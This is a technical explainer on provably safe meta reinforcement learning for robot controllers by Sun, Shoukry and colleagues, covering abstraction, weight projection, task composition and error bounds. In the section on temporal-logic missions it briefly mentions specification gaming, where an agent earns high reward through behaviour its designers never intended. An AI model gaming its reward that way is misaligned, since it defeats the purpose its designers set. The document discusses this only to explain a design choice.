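# Provably safe meta reinforcement learning by abstraction: the work of Yasser Shoukry, Xiaowu Sun and colleagues

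## The problem and the three papers that address it

Provably safe meta reinforcement learning by abstraction is a method for building neural-network controllers for robots. It aims to produce a controller that can take on a task not specified during training and still comes with a mathematical proof that the robot will not run into anything. Sun, Fatnassi and colleagues introduced the method in *Provably Safe Model-Based Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which they presented that December at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. It is the second of three papers and builds on Sun and Shoukry's *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (February 2021), which covers a robot with one task, fixed in advance. Sun and Shoukry's *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) extends the work to a wider range of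 tasks.

A small wheeled robot has to cross a room to reach a marked area on the far side, with crates in between. The engineers did not know beforehand where the crates or the marked area would be, so they could not plan a route. They could, however, prepare a controller, the rule that turns the robot's measured position and heading into a command, such as how sharply to turn. In a neural-network controller, this rule is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the commands are good.

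Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights by trial and error. The robot, usually a simulated one, tries actions, a reward function scores the outcomes, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards actions that scored well. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a controller for one task, while meta reinforcement learning trains on several tasks so that the agent can adapt quickly to another. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal as adapting to new tasks drawn from a given distribution. For the robot, each task would be a different room.

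A controller's good record in its training rooms does not prove that it will be safe in a new one. Training rewards average performance, so a controller that crosses safely from 999 of 1,000 starting points and hits a crate from the other still has an excellent score, and the score does not show which starting point is the bad one. This is a problem even in the training rooms. A new room adds another, because the average covered only rooms of a particular kind, and meta reinforcement learning agents often behave erratically on tasks outside the distribution they trained on. One known cause of failure, mentioned in the 2022 extension, is tasks that lie in different homotopy classes. Two routes belong to different classes if neither can bend smoothly into the other without passing through an obstacle. For example, a route to the left of a crate and a route to its right are in different classes,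 and a compromise between them goes through the crate.

Sun and Shoukry list three drawbacks of existing meta reinforcement learning: no formal guarantee that the agent will generalise to unseen tasks, no formal guarantee of safety, and no way to interpret what the network has learned. Researchers were still working on the safety problem in 2026. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, call safety requirements underexplored in earlier work, and train an agent to estimate the probability that it will stay out of unsafe regions indefinitely, given its physical state and its belief about the task. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) presents an algorithm with a proof of safety on the new task. Its experiments use gridworlds, where an agent moves between the squares of a board, whereas the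 Irvine papers deal with robots that move continuously.

### Earlier ways to make a learned controller safe

Both the February 2021 paper and the 2022 extension group earlier work by whether it addresses safety during training, after training, or while the robot is running.

Approaches that address safety during training change what the learning algorithm optimises. Engineers add penalties for dangerous behaviour to the reward, maximise the reward subject to a constraint, or use statistical regression that estimates the uncertainty in its predictions. These methods make accidents rarer, but Sun and Shoukry object that they give no provable guarantee about the resulting controller.

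Verification after training can prove that a neural network controller is safe. An engineer applies a formal tool to the trained network, for example a solver that determines whether any input satisfies a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, such as "the robot starts here and ends up inside a crate". If no such input exists, the controller is safe. If one does, the engineer knows that the controller fails but still has no procedure for training a safe controller.

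Run-time intervention leaves the network unchanged and filters its output. A second mechanism checks each command against a set of safe commands and overrides unsafe ones before they take effect. Engineers can compute that set with Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, which identifies the states from which a collision can still be avoided, or with barrier certificates, which are functions that mark a boundary around the dangerous states. Sun and Shoukry find that such methods require heavy computation, are limited to particular controller structures, or depend on assumptions about the system model.

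These categories overlap. Lyapunov methods, which prove that a system settles into a desired behaviour, are classed under training in the February 2021 paper and under run-time intervention in the 2022 extension. The criticism in both is that they guarantee stability, which is different from safety. The objection about model assumptions also applies to some extent to the Irvine method, whose proofs require a model of how the robot moves. The Irvine method differs from the others in using formal verification techniques before and during training to determine which networks the training can produce.

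### States, steps and reach-avoid tasks

The state of a system is the list of numbers that determines what it can do next. For the wheeled robot in the February 2021 paper there are three: two coordinates and a heading. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the command. Time advances in discrete steps, so the rule has the form

$$x^{(t+1)} = f(x^{(t)}, u^{(t)}),$$

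where $x$ is the state, $u$ the command and $t$ counts the steps. The wheeled robot's rule is simple. In a step of length 0.1, a robot with speed 1 moves 0.1 units in the direction it is facing, and a turn command of 0.5 rotates its heading by 0.05 radians. The rule is nonlinear all the same, because the change in the coordinates depends on the sine and cosine of the heading.

A reach-avoid task has two parts. Safety requires that the state never lies inside an obstacle. Liveness requires that the state lies in the goal region at some step before a time limit. The two are very different demands: a robot that never moves can be perfectly safe and will never be live. In the 2022 extension the formal statement for a time limit of $H$ steps, a goal region $X_{\text{goal}}$ and obstacles $O_1,\dots,O_c$ is

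$$\text{safety: } x^{(k)} \notin O_i \text{ for all } k \le H \text{ and all } i; \qquad \text{liveness: } x^{(k)} \in X_{\text{goal}} \text{ for some } k \le H.$$

The February 2021 paper defines safety more strictly, requiring the robot to avoid the obstacles at every future step, with no time limit. Both definitions apply only at the steps themselves, so they don't rule out a collision between one step and the next.

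### Networks as piecewise affine controllers

The whole method relies on the fact that every ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, a common type of neural network, computes a continuous piecewise affine function. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and replaces every negative result with zero. As a result, the input space divides into finitely many regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. For example, the one-input function $u = 2\max(0,x) - 3\max(0,x-1)$ equals $0$ for negative $x$, $2x$ between 0 and 1, and $3 - x$ beyond 1.

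So even when a network's weights are hard to interpret, we can describe it simply by its regions and the coefficients that apply in each. The wheeled robot has three state variables and one command, so each region needs four coefficients (three multipliers and a constant). Sun and Shoukry bound these coefficients and divide the permitted range into cells, called controller partitions. Each partition represents the family of controllers whose coefficients lie in that cell. This lets them ask a question about every network in the family at once, before training any of them.

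### A finite model of a continuous room

The robot can be in infinitely many states, so no computer can check them one by one. Abstraction replaces them with a finite number of cells, called abstract states, each covering a small range of positions and headings. For every abstract state and every controller partition, reachability software computes a region that is certain to contain every state the robot could be in one step later. The region may be larger than necessary. If it touches another cell, the finite model includes an arrow from the original cell to that one, labelled with the controller partition.

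The February 2021 paper illustrates this with three abstract states, $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, and two controller partitions, $P_1$ and $P_2$. An arrow labelled $P_2$ leads from $q_1$ to the obstacle, so only $P_1$ is allowed in $q_1$. Both partitions are safe in $q_2$. Both may lead to the obstacle from $q_3$, so the method marks $q_3$ unsafe and does not guarantee the safety of a robot that starts there. In a larger model, the method works backwards from the obstacles. It marks an abstract state unsafe if every available partition might take the robot into a state already marked unsafe, and repeats this until it finds no new unsafe states.

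This is deliberately pessimistic. The computed regions can be too large but never too small, which makes a proof possible. However, the method may reject a cell from which a careful controller would have been fine, so the guarantee may exclude some good starting positions.

The regions behind the arrows depend on the robot's dynamics, the cell and the controller family, but not on the positions of the crates. The crates only determine which cells are forbidden. We can add that information later, which suggests training the networks before we know the room's layout.

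### From one task to many

Sun and Shoukry did not yet take that step in the February 2021 paper, where the obstacles and the goal are fixed from the start. The method finds the safe controller partitions for each abstract state, picks one that also seems likely to lead towards the goal, trains a small local network for that state, and joins the local networks into a single controller. During training, a weight projection corrects the last layer of each network so that its behaviour stays within the chosen partition. Safety then holds by construction. Liveness, which here means reaching the goal, depends on how well the networks have learned and needs a separate check. The claim in the paper's conclusion that the framework removes the need for verification after training is therefore true of collisions but not of reaching the goal.

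The same conclusion proposes, as future work, using the abstract model to generalise across tasks in a meta-learning setting. That conclusion is from the revised version of the February 2021 paper, which went online on 5 September 2021. The conference paper, which does this work, had gone online two days earlier.

In the conference paper, the environment, the obstacles and the goal may all differ from anything in the training data. Training produces a set of neural-network controllers, and once the task is known, the framework selects some of them and composes them into the final controller. It uses the finite model in both training and composition. The dynamics are nonlinear and uncertain, and the test case is a wheeled robot in cluttered environments that were absent from training. The mission is simple, since according to the 2022 extension, the conference paper covered only the generation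 of collision-free trajectories.

The 2022 extension allows much more complex missions, written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about the order of events. For example, a mission can require a robot to eventually visit region A, then B or C, and avoid D throughout. Such a mission needs memory because the right command at a given spot may depend on whether the robot has already visited A. The finite model supplies this memory. Sun and Shoukry also prefer logic to a reward function because an agent can earn a high reward through behaviour its designer never wanted, a problem known as specification gaming.

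The extension also requires the engineer to know less about the robot. Training needs only a nominal model, which can be a simulator without explicit equations. The difference between this model and the real robot is included only at run time, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an expected error and a variance for each state and command. The next state is then probabilistic, so the finite model becomes a Markov decision process, in which each action has a probability of leading to each possible next state.

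Sun and Shoukry list several other additions to the conference paper: the formal training algorithm, the theoretical analysis, the techniques for speeding up the computation, the implementation on a real vehicle and the comparison with meta reinforcement learning algorithms. Some of these had at least partly appeared in earlier work. The weight projection central to the training algorithm was already in the February 2021 paper, whose revised version also reports a test on a small robotic car. The conference paper's abstract already claims theoretical guarantees of correctness, so the analysis in the extension is probably a fuller version, covering missions and uncertainties that the earlier work left out.

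The extended framework is the first chapter of Sun's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Systems* (University of California, Irvine, 2022). Shoukry chaired the committee, and Sun thanks Fatnassi and Santa Cruz in the acknowledgements as colleagues in the Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems Lab.

A journal version of the extension, Sun and Shoukry (2024), appeared under the same title in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in April 2024. Its abstract is more exact about the missions covered, naming a bounded fragment of linear temporal logic, in which every requirement has a time limit, and a co-safe fragment, in which a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to show that the robot has succeeded. The paper also compares the method with other attempts to combine logic and reinforcement learning, some of which work only with finitely many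 states and commands, while others may have to train additional controllers for a new mission. Sun and Shoukry's method needs no new networks for an unseen mission, but they acknowledge that it has to do some computing once the mission is known.

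## How the controllers are trained and then selected

The computation has two stages, one before the task is known and one after. Sun and colleagues outline both in the abstract of the six-page conference paper, and the 2022 extension describes the steps in full. The extension leaves the robot's exact dynamics unspecified until run time, so the software can't compute the finite model's transitions in advance. Training therefore uses only the model's two grids and an approximate simulator.

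### Two grids and a library

The cells of both grids are equal-sided boxes. For the wheeled robot, an abstract state has three dimensions and a controller partition has four.

As a simple example, a system might have one state variable $x$ and one command $u$, and one of its abstract states might be the interval from 1 to 2. A controller for this system has two coefficients in each linear region, a slope and an offset. One controller partition might allow slopes from −1 to −0.5 and offsets from 0 to 0.5. The controller at the centre of that partition is $\kappa(x) = -0.75x + 0.25$.

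With $N$ abstract states and $M$ controller partitions, the library contains $N \times M$ local networks, one for each pair. In the February 2021 paper, Sun and Shoukry needed only one network per abstract state because they knew the task and could choose a partition before training. When the task is unknown, any partition could be the right one for any abstract state.

Each network trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update to the controller small. The reward for giving command $u$ in state $x$ is

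$$r(x,u) = -w_1\,c(x,u) - w_2\,\lVert u-\kappa(x)\rVert.$$

Here $c(x,u)$ is a cost, such as the energy the command uses, and $\kappa(x)$ is the command that the controller at the centre of the assigned partition would give. The positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the balance between lowering this cost and staying close to the assigned behaviour. The reward contains no goal or obstacles, so each local network learns only to carry out one kind of manoeuvre at low cost in one small part of the state space. The selection stage does all the route-finding.

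The reward encourages a network to stay in its partition but can't force it to. Suppose the cost in the one-variable example is $u^2$. With $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 1$, the command with the highest immediate reward is always $\kappa(x)$ itself. With both weights equal to 1, it is −0.5 everywhere in the cell, which corresponds to a controller with slope 0 and offset −0.5, both outside the partition. A proof needs a guarantee that the network stays in its partition, and the weight projection provides it.

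### The weight projection

The projection changes only the network's last layer. Afterwards, the coefficients must satisfy the partition's limits in every linear region that overlaps the network's abstract state. They don't matter in the other regions, because the network is never used there.

The hidden layers, meaning all the layers before the last, output $h(x)$. The last layer doesn't replace negative results with zero, so the network computes $W h(x) + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are the last layer's weights and constants. Two linear regions meet where some hidden neuron switches between zero and a positive output. $W$ and $b$ don't affect where this happens, so changing them leaves the linear regions intact.

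It also keeps the algebra simple. Within region $i$, the hidden layers compute a known affine function, $h(x) = A_i x + d_i$, so the coefficients of the whole network there are

$$\text{multipliers: } W A_i, \qquad \text{constants: } W d_i + b.$$

In each linear region of the network, the controller's coefficients depend linearly on the output layer's weights $W$ and biases $b$. Since the partition is a box, requiring the coefficients to lie inside it gives a list of linear inequalities. If the projection also changed the hidden layers, the regions would move and the unknown weights would multiply one another.

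Many choices of $W$ and $b$ may satisfy the inequalities. Ideally the projection would pick the one that changes the network's output least, judged by the largest change anywhere in the cell $q$. Sun and Shoukry instead minimise an upper bound on that change:

$$\max_{x\in q}\lVert \text{change in output at } x\rVert_1 \;\le\; \max_{x\in V}\sum_{i,j}|\Delta W_{ij}|\,h_j(x)+\sum_i|\Delta b_i|,$$

where $\Delta W$ and $\Delta b$ are the changes to the weights and constants, and $V$ is the set of corners of the linear regions, cut off at the edges of the cell. The bound adds up the sizes of all the changes as if none of them cancelled out. Within each region it is an affine function of $x$, so it is largest at a corner, and there are only finitely many corners to check. The result is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves efficiently.

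In the example, suppose the hidden layer passes $x$ through unchanged and training ended with the output $-1.2x + 0.3$. The offset is acceptable, but the slope is too steep. The corners are 1 and 2, so the program minimises $2|\Delta W| + |\Delta b|$. It changes the slope to −1 and keeps the offset at 0.3, so the output changes by $0.2x$, which is at most 0.4.

Moving the offset to 0 as well would have changed the output less, since the new output, $-x$, differs from the original by at most 0.1 anywhere in the cell. The program does not choose this option because the bound adds the two changes to get $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$, even though they partly cancel. The projection can therefore change a network more than necessary, which may reduce its performance, but the network still ends up in its partition.

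The program may also have no solution. If every hidden neuron outputs zero in some part of the cell, the network's slope there is zero whatever the last layer's weights are, so it cannot be between −1 and −0.5. The projection theorem in the 2022 extension describes the solution but does not show that one exists. When there is none, an engineer would presumably have to retrain the network from different starting weights.

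Solving the linear program takes little computation, but listing the linear regions may take a lot. For networks with one hidden layer, the listing time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Deeper networks in general may have no such limit, although specialised tools can list their regions. The library avoids most of the difficulty by using very small networks. One hidden layer of six neurons divides a three-dimensional state space into at most 42 regions, while one of 128 neurons can produce almost 350,000. The composed controller can still be complicated because it combines the regions of many small networks.

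The training algorithm alternates between PPO and projection for a fixed number of rounds. One round may be enough, since Sun and Shoukry found in the February 2021 paper that the trained networks performed well with a single projection at the end. Training had already pushed the networks towards the right partition, so the projection usually changed little.

### From a new task to an activation map

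At run time, the software receives the mission, the workspace, the robot's possible starting states and its exact dynamics, including random error. It first computes the abstract model's transition probabilities. The probability of moving from abstract state $q$ to abstract state $q'$ under partition $\mathcal{P}$ is

$$\hat t(q' \mid q,\mathcal{P}) = \int_{q'} t(dx' \mid z,\kappa(z)),$$

where $t$ is the probability distribution of the robot's next state, $z$ is the centre of $q$ and $\kappa$ is the controller at the centre of $\mathcal{P}$. In words, the software places the robot in the middle of the cell, applies the partition's central controller, and calculates how likely the robot is to land in $q'$.

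Suppose that in the one-variable example the next state is $x + u$ plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. From the centre of the cell, 1.5, the central controller gives the command −0.875, so the expected next state is 0.625. The robot then has a 67% chance of landing between 0 and 1 and a 22% chance of staying between 1 and 2. Almost all of the remaining 11% is the chance of landing between −1 and 0.

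The same calculation is used for every state in the cell and every controller in the partition, which introduces an error that Sun and Shoukry bound separately. The weight projection makes this substitution reasonable because it keeps the real network close to the central controller. The formula doesn't contain the trained weights, so the software can build the model even if some of the networks haven't been trained yet.

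The actions in the finite model are families of controllers, so the command can vary with the robot's exact position inside a cell. Most planners of this kind use ranges of commands instead.

Next, standard software translates the mission into a finite automaton, a small machine that records how much of the mission the robot has completed. For example, if the mission is to visit A, then B or C, and to avoid D until both visits are done, the automaton needs four states: A not yet visited, A visited, mission complete, and mission failed. The software labels each abstract state with the facts that hold there, such as being inside D, and these labels determine when the automaton changes state. If the edge of a crate cuts through a cell, the label is ambiguous, and the cautious choice is to treat the whole cell as part of the crate.

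The software then combines the two models. Each state of the combined model is a pair $(q, s)$, where $q$ is the robot's cell and $s$ is the automaton's state, which provides the memory that such missions need. With 1,000 cells and the four-state automaton, there are up to 4,000 pairs.

Dynamic programming chooses the networks by working backwards from the time limit $H$. Let $\hat V_k(q,s)$ be the highest probability of completing the mission in the $H-k$ steps that remain after step $k$, and let $G$ be the set of automaton states that count as success. At the time limit, $\hat V_H(q,s)$ is 1 if $s$ is in $G$ and 0 otherwise. For earlier steps,

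$$\hat Q_k(q,s,\mathcal{P}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s\in G,\\ \displaystyle\sum_{q',s'} \hat V_{k+1}(q',s')\,\hat t(q',s'\mid q,s,\mathcal{P}) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

$$\hat V_k(q,s) = \max_{\mathcal{P}} \hat Q_k(q,s,\mathcal{P}).$$

The probability $\hat t(q',s'\mid q,s,\mathcal{P})$ equals $\hat t(q'\mid q,\mathcal{P})$ if entering $q'$ moves the automaton from $s$ to $s'$, and is zero otherwise. So the value of a partition is the average of the success probabilities at the states it might lead to, weighted by how likely it is to lead to each. In the example, suppose the chance of success at the next step is 0.9 from the interval between 0 and 1, 0.5 from the interval between 1 and 2, and zero from anywhere else. The partition then has a value of about 0.71, and the software picks it unless another partition has a higher value.

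The activation map records these winning partitions by assigning one local network to each combination of time step, cell and automaton state. As the robot moves, the controller finds the cell that contains the current state, looks up the network and applies its output. It then updates the automaton and repeats. The command can change abruptly when the robot crosses into another cell, because neighbouring networks don't have to give the same output at the border.

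The February 2021 paper switched between local networks inside one large network. For each cell, a layer with fixed weights multiplied the local network's output by 1 if the robot was in that cell and by 0 otherwise, and the controller added up the results. Unlike this switching, the activation map also depends on the automaton's state, so it can distinguish a robot that has visited A from one that hasn't.

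### A toy example with twelve networks

Sun and Shoukry illustrate the process with a robot in a two-dimensional workspace, which they divide into six abstract states, $q_1$ to $q_6$. With two controller partitions, $\mathcal{P}_1$ and $\mathcal{P}_2$, the library contains twelve networks, all trained before any of the three tasks is known.

| Task | Reach | Avoid | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
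| 1 | $q_6$ | $q_4$ | 3 steps |
| 2 | $q_5$ | $q_3$ | 4 steps |
| 3 | $q_5$ | $q_3$ | 3 steps |

The robot's dynamics also differ from task to task, but the first two tasks lead to the same transitions between cells. The third leads to different ones. A change in how the robot moves affects the finite model only if it changes where the robot is likely to land.

For simplicity, every transition in the example has probability 1. Every value in the recursion is then 0 or 1, and choosing the networks means finding a path. In the first task, the calculation starts by giving $q_6$ the value 1 and works backward for three steps. At each step, any permitted cell with a transition into a cell that already has the value 1 also gets the value 1. The forbidden cell $q_4$ always has the value 0, so no chosen path goes through it. In $q_1$, the software selects the network for $\mathcal{P}_1$, which controls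 the robot from every position in that cell.

The same library serves all three tasks without any retraining. Only the finite model and the activation map change.

### Training only part of the library

A fine grid makes the full library very large, and most tasks use only a small part of it. One shortcut in the 2022 extension is to run the selection stage on each of a set of training tasks and train only the networks used in the resulting activation maps. With this shortcut, the method most resembles ordinary meta reinforcement learning, because building the full library doesn't require any training tasks.

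A new task may then call for a network that doesn't exist. The software looks for the closest one in the library, using the distance

$$\alpha_1\,\lVert \text{difference between cell centres}\rVert + \alpha_2\,\lVert \text{difference between partition centres}\rVert_{\max},$$

where the engineer chooses the positive weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and the second term is the largest difference in any single coefficient. It copies that network's weights, fine-tunes them with a few episodes of PPO, applies the weight projection for the new partition and adds the result to the library. However unsuitable the copied network was, a successful projection puts the new one in the right partition, so the guarantee is the same as for a network trained in advance. In the published algorithm, this happens when the robot reaches the point where it needs the network, so the robot may have to wait.

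This shortcut works well if the training tasks are varied enough that, at each point, the behaviour the new task requires is close to what some training task required there. That training task can differ from point to point. For example, the left turn at the start might come from one room and the right turn near the goal from another. Sun and Shoukry contrast this with the usual assumption in meta reinforcement learning, that the controller for the new task resembles the controller for a single training task everywhere. They conclude that their method needs less variety in its training tasks.

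### Demonstrations and finer grids

Computing transition probabilities for every partition in every cell can also take a long time, especially if the robot's random error isn't normally distributed. Expert demonstrations, such as recordings of a person steering the robot, can reduce the work. The software first trains a single ordinary network to imitate the demonstrations. At the centre of each cell, it compares that network's command with the commands from the partitions' central controllers and picks the $I$ partitions with the most similar commands. The engineer sets $I$. The software then computes transition probabilities only for those partitions.

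The imitating network never controls the robot, so it doesn't have to be safe. If its suggestions are poor, the dynamic programming has worse options to choose from and computes a lower probability of success. The more serious limitation is that the demonstrations have to show the robot completing the task. This requirement is hard to meet when the task has only just become known, and an engineer without demonstrations has to compute the full model.

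The last shortcut is to start with large cells and shrink them only if necessary. A coarse grid takes less computation, but it may offer too few choices, and the calculation at each cell's centre is less accurate for the rest of the cell. The engineer sets a required probability of success, $p$. If the computed probability is below $p$ for any starting state, the software halves the sides of the boxes in both grids, doubles $I$ and builds the model again. Once the probability is high enough, it fills the gaps in the library by fine-tuning the nearest existing networks. Sun and Shoukry offer this as a simple example and note that other ways of refining a grid would also work.

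Refinement quickly increases the amount of computation. For the wheeled robot, each halving multiplies the number of abstract states by 8 and the number of controller partitions by 16, so a full library would need 128 times as many networks. With demonstrations, the number of state-partition pairs for which the software computes transitions grows only 16-fold. The published loop stops only when the computed probability reaches $p$, so if no controller can complete the mission that reliably, an engineer has to limit the number of halvings.

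## What is proved, and on what assumptions

In the February 2021 paper, Sun and Shoukry prove that a robot that moves as the model predicts will never enter an obstacle. In the 2022 extension, the robot's motion is partly random, and they prove that the computed probability of completing the mission is close to the true probability. In the abstract of the conference paper, Sun and colleagues mention theoretical guarantees for uncertain nonlinear systems but don't specify whether these are absolute or probabilistic. The theorems below come from the other two papers.

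### Safety at every future step

For an abstract state $q$ and a controller partition $\mathcal{P}$, the states that the robot could occupy one step later are

$$\text{Post}(q,\mathcal{P}) = \{\, f(x,K(x)) : x\in q,\ K\in\mathcal{P} \,\},$$

where $K(x)$ is the command that the coefficients $K$ produce in state $x$. The reachability software computes a larger set in its place, and $\text{Next}(q,\mathcal{P})$ is the list of cells that this larger set touches.

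Starting from the obstacle cells, $U_0$, the backward search has marked these cells as unsafe after round $k$:

$$U_k = U_{k-1} \cup \{\, q : \text{Next}(q,\mathcal{P}) \text{ contains a cell of } U_{k-1} \text{ for every } \mathcal{P} \,\}.$$

There are finitely many cells and the search never unmarks one, so eventually a round marks no new cells and the search stops. The cells still unmarked are the safe ones. Each has at least one partition that leads only to safe cells, since otherwise the search would have marked it.

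Theorem 5 of the February 2021 paper extends this from cells to the robot. Suppose the robot is at $x$ in a safe cell, and its controller's coefficients there belong to a partition that leads only to safe cells. Its next state is in $\text{Post}(q,\mathcal{P})$, so it is in the larger computed set, and therefore in a safe cell. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the robot never leaves the safe cells, none of which contains an obstacle.

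The only property of the controller that the proof uses is that its coefficients stay in the right partition, which the weight projection ensures. The safety guarantee therefore holds regardless of how well the network has learned, how many linear regions it has inside the cell, or whether the command jumps at the border between two cells.

The grid must cover every state the robot could reach, so an engineer should treat everything beyond the grid's edge as an obstacle. The robot must also start in a safe cell, and safe cells may be very few in a cluttered room with a coarse grid.

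### Why the same argument doesn't reach the goal

The arrows in this finite model show where the robot might go. This is enough to rule out collisions, but not to prove that the robot reaches the goal, which depends on where it actually goes.

The one-variable system from the previous section shows the difference. Without random error, its next state is $x + u$. Suppose the obstacle covers everything above 2 and the goal is the interval from 0 to 1. In the cell from 1 to 2, with slopes from −1 to −0.5 and offsets from 0 to 0.5, the next state is always between 0 and 1.5, so no controller in the partition can drive the robot into the obstacle from this cell. The central controller, $u = -0.75x + 0.25$, takes the robot from 2 to 0.75, inside the goal, in one step. But $u = -0.5x + 0.5$, at a corner of the same partition, takes it from 2 to 1.5, then to 1.25, then to 1.125, halving the distance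 to the goal at each step without ever reaching it.

To improve the odds of reaching the goal, Sun and Shoukry build another finite model that works backwards from each cell to the states from which some controller in a partition could reach it in one step. They use this model to rank the safe partitions. The best partition for a cell is the one where, from the largest share of the cell's volume, some controller could reach a cell fewer arrows from the goal. A high rank does not guarantee that the controller chosen from the partition will reach the goal. In the example, every state in the cell has some controller in the partition that would take it to the goal, but the corner controller still fails.

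Their Theorem 10 gives a condition that does guarantee arrival. From every state in a cell, the trained network must move the robot to a cell ranked closer to the goal. If all the local networks meet this condition, the number of arrows left to the goal falls at every step until it reaches zero. An engineer has to check the condition after training, but can do so one cell at a time and retrain only the networks that fail.

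### The error in the computed probability

In the 2022 extension, the robot's random error follows a normal distribution, which gives every region some probability, however small. A set that contained every possible next state would include the obstacles, so absolute safety is out of reach. Theorem V.1 instead compares two probabilities. One is $p(x,s)$, the true probability that the robot completes the mission from state $x$ with the automaton in state $s$. The other is $\hat V_0(q,s)$, the value that dynamic programming computes for the cell $q$ containing $x$. The theorem states that

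$$|p(x,s) - \hat V_0(q,s)| \le HZ\Delta,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $Z$ is the number of automaton states, and

$$\Delta = \max_i\left(\Lambda_i\eta_q + B_iL_i\eta_q + B_i\eta_{\mathcal{P}}\,\mathcal{L}_X\sqrt{m(n+1)}\right).$$

The maximum is over all the cells $i$ of the state grid.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\eta_q$, $\eta_{\mathcal{P}}$ | Side lengths of the cells in the state grid and the controller grid |
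| $\Lambda_i$ | Limit on how fast the distribution of the next state changes as the robot's position in cell $i$ changes |
| $B_i$ | Limit on how fast that distribution changes as the command changes |
| $L_i$ | Limit on how fast a local network's command changes across cell $i$ |
| $\mathcal{L}_X$ | Limit on the length of the state vector |
| $n$, $m$ | Numbers of state variables and commands |

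The limits $\Lambda_i$, $B_i$ and $L_i$ are Lipschitz constants, or totals of them. A Lipschitz constant limits how much an output can change per unit of change in the input. For example, if two states in cell $i$ are 0.1 apart and the robot receives the same command in both, the two distributions of the next state differ by at most $0.1\Lambda_i$, summed over all possible next states.

Each term of $\Delta$ accounts for one approximation in the finite model. The model places the robot at the centre of its cell, but the real robot may be elsewhere in the cell. There, the same command has a slightly different effect ($\Lambda_i\eta_q$), and the network gives a slightly different command ($B_iL_i\eta_q$). The model also replaces the network with the central controller of its partition, which adds the last term. The square root converts a limit on each coefficient into a limit on the whole command.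 It equals 2 for the wheeled robot, which has three state variables and one command.

The proof works by induction, backwards from the time limit. At step $H$ the mission is either complete or not, so both probabilities are 1 or both are 0, and there is no error. Now suppose the error at step $k+1$ is at most $(H-k-1)Z\Delta$. At step $k$, moving the robot to the centre of its cell changes the true probability by at most $Z(\Lambda_i\eta_q + B_iL_i\eta_q)$. Replacing the network with the central controller adds at most $ZB_i\eta_{\mathcal{P}}\,\mathcal{L}_X\sqrt{m(n+1)}$. The remaining error is the error from later steps, averaged over the places the robot could land, so it is at most $(H-k-1)Z\Delta$. The total is at most $(H-k)Z\Delta$, which at step 0 is $HZ\Delta$.

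The factor $Z$ seems unnecessary. It enters the proof because Sun and Shoukry count the difference between two distributions once for every automaton state. But each landing place leads to exactly one automaton state, so counting the difference once should be enough, and the bound would become $H\Delta$.

### How fine the grid has to be

For a mission of 35 steps with three automaton states (still travelling, arrived and collided), the bound is $105\Delta$. It guarantees an error below 0.05 only if $\Delta$ is below about 0.0005. Without the factor $Z$, a $\Delta$ below about 0.0014 would be enough.

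In the one-variable example with a random error of standard deviation 0.5, $\Lambda$ and $B$ are each at least $\sqrt{2/\pi}/0.5$, or about 1.6. The state cell has side 1, the controller partition has side 0.5, the slope is at least 0.5 in size, and $x$ can be as large as 2. The three terms are therefore at least about 1.6, 0.8 and 2.3, and $\Delta$ is at least 4.7. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is useless on this grid even for a single step. Both grids would have to be nearly 10,000 times finer to bring the 35-step error below 0.05.

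Sun and Shoukry point out that refining the grids can make the bound as small as desired, but the computation required rises steeply, and they give no value of $\Delta$ for any experiment in the extension. The computed probabilities may still be much more accurate than the bound guarantees, because the proof uses the worst case at every step and real errors partly cancel. If so, the evidence for their accuracy is experimental.

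### Closeness to the best controller

Theorem V.2 shows that the success probabilities of the neural-network controller and the best possible controller of any kind differ by at most $HZ(\Delta + \Delta^*)$. $\Delta^*$ has the same formula as $\Delta$, except that the third term is doubled and $L_i$ is replaced by $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{P}}$, a limit on the size of the controller coefficients. The proof compares each controller's success probability with the computed value $\hat V_0$ and adds the two errors, so it doesn't require finding the best controller, which would be intractable.

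Sun and Shoukry omit the details of the half of the proof that concerns the best controller. That half presumably requires the permitted coefficients to be wide enough to produce the best command in every cell. If those coefficients rule out a sharp turn that the mission needs, a finer grid won't help.

Sun and Shoukry introduce the shortcut that uses demonstrations as one of several improvements that keep the same guarantees. This is right for Theorem V.1, because the software still computes a value for the networks it selects, however few it considers. It is more doubtful for Theorem V.2, because the demonstrations may cause the software to skip the best partition.

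### A trustworthy probability can be low

A computed success probability can be accurate and still be low. Suppose a robot travels 0.3 metres per step and the goal is 12 metres away. In 35 steps it can cover only 10.5 metres, so the correct probability is essentially zero whatever networks are in the library. A corollary in the extension shows that if refining the grids raises the computed probability to $p$ from every starting state, the true probability is at least $p - HZ\Delta$.

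So the claim that the controllers are guaranteed to generalise to unseen tasks needs careful reading. Before the robot moves, the engineer can use the method to estimate its chance of success and decide whether to send it.

The probability also covers the whole mission, so late arrivals and collisions both count as failures. If the computed value is 0.90 and the error bound is 0.05, the robot may fail up to 15% of the time, and any of those failures could be a collision with a crate. An engineer who can tolerate lateness but not collisions has to calculate the collision probability separately. Under the February 2021 guarantee, by contrast, a robot that fails to reach its goal still doesn't collide.

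### Testing the assumptions

Both guarantees apply to a model of the robot, so the most important assumption is that the model is right. For the vehicle tests in the February 2021 paper, Sun and Shoukry allowed for model error by adding a bounded disturbance to the reachable sets. The proof then holds as long as the real error stays within that bound.

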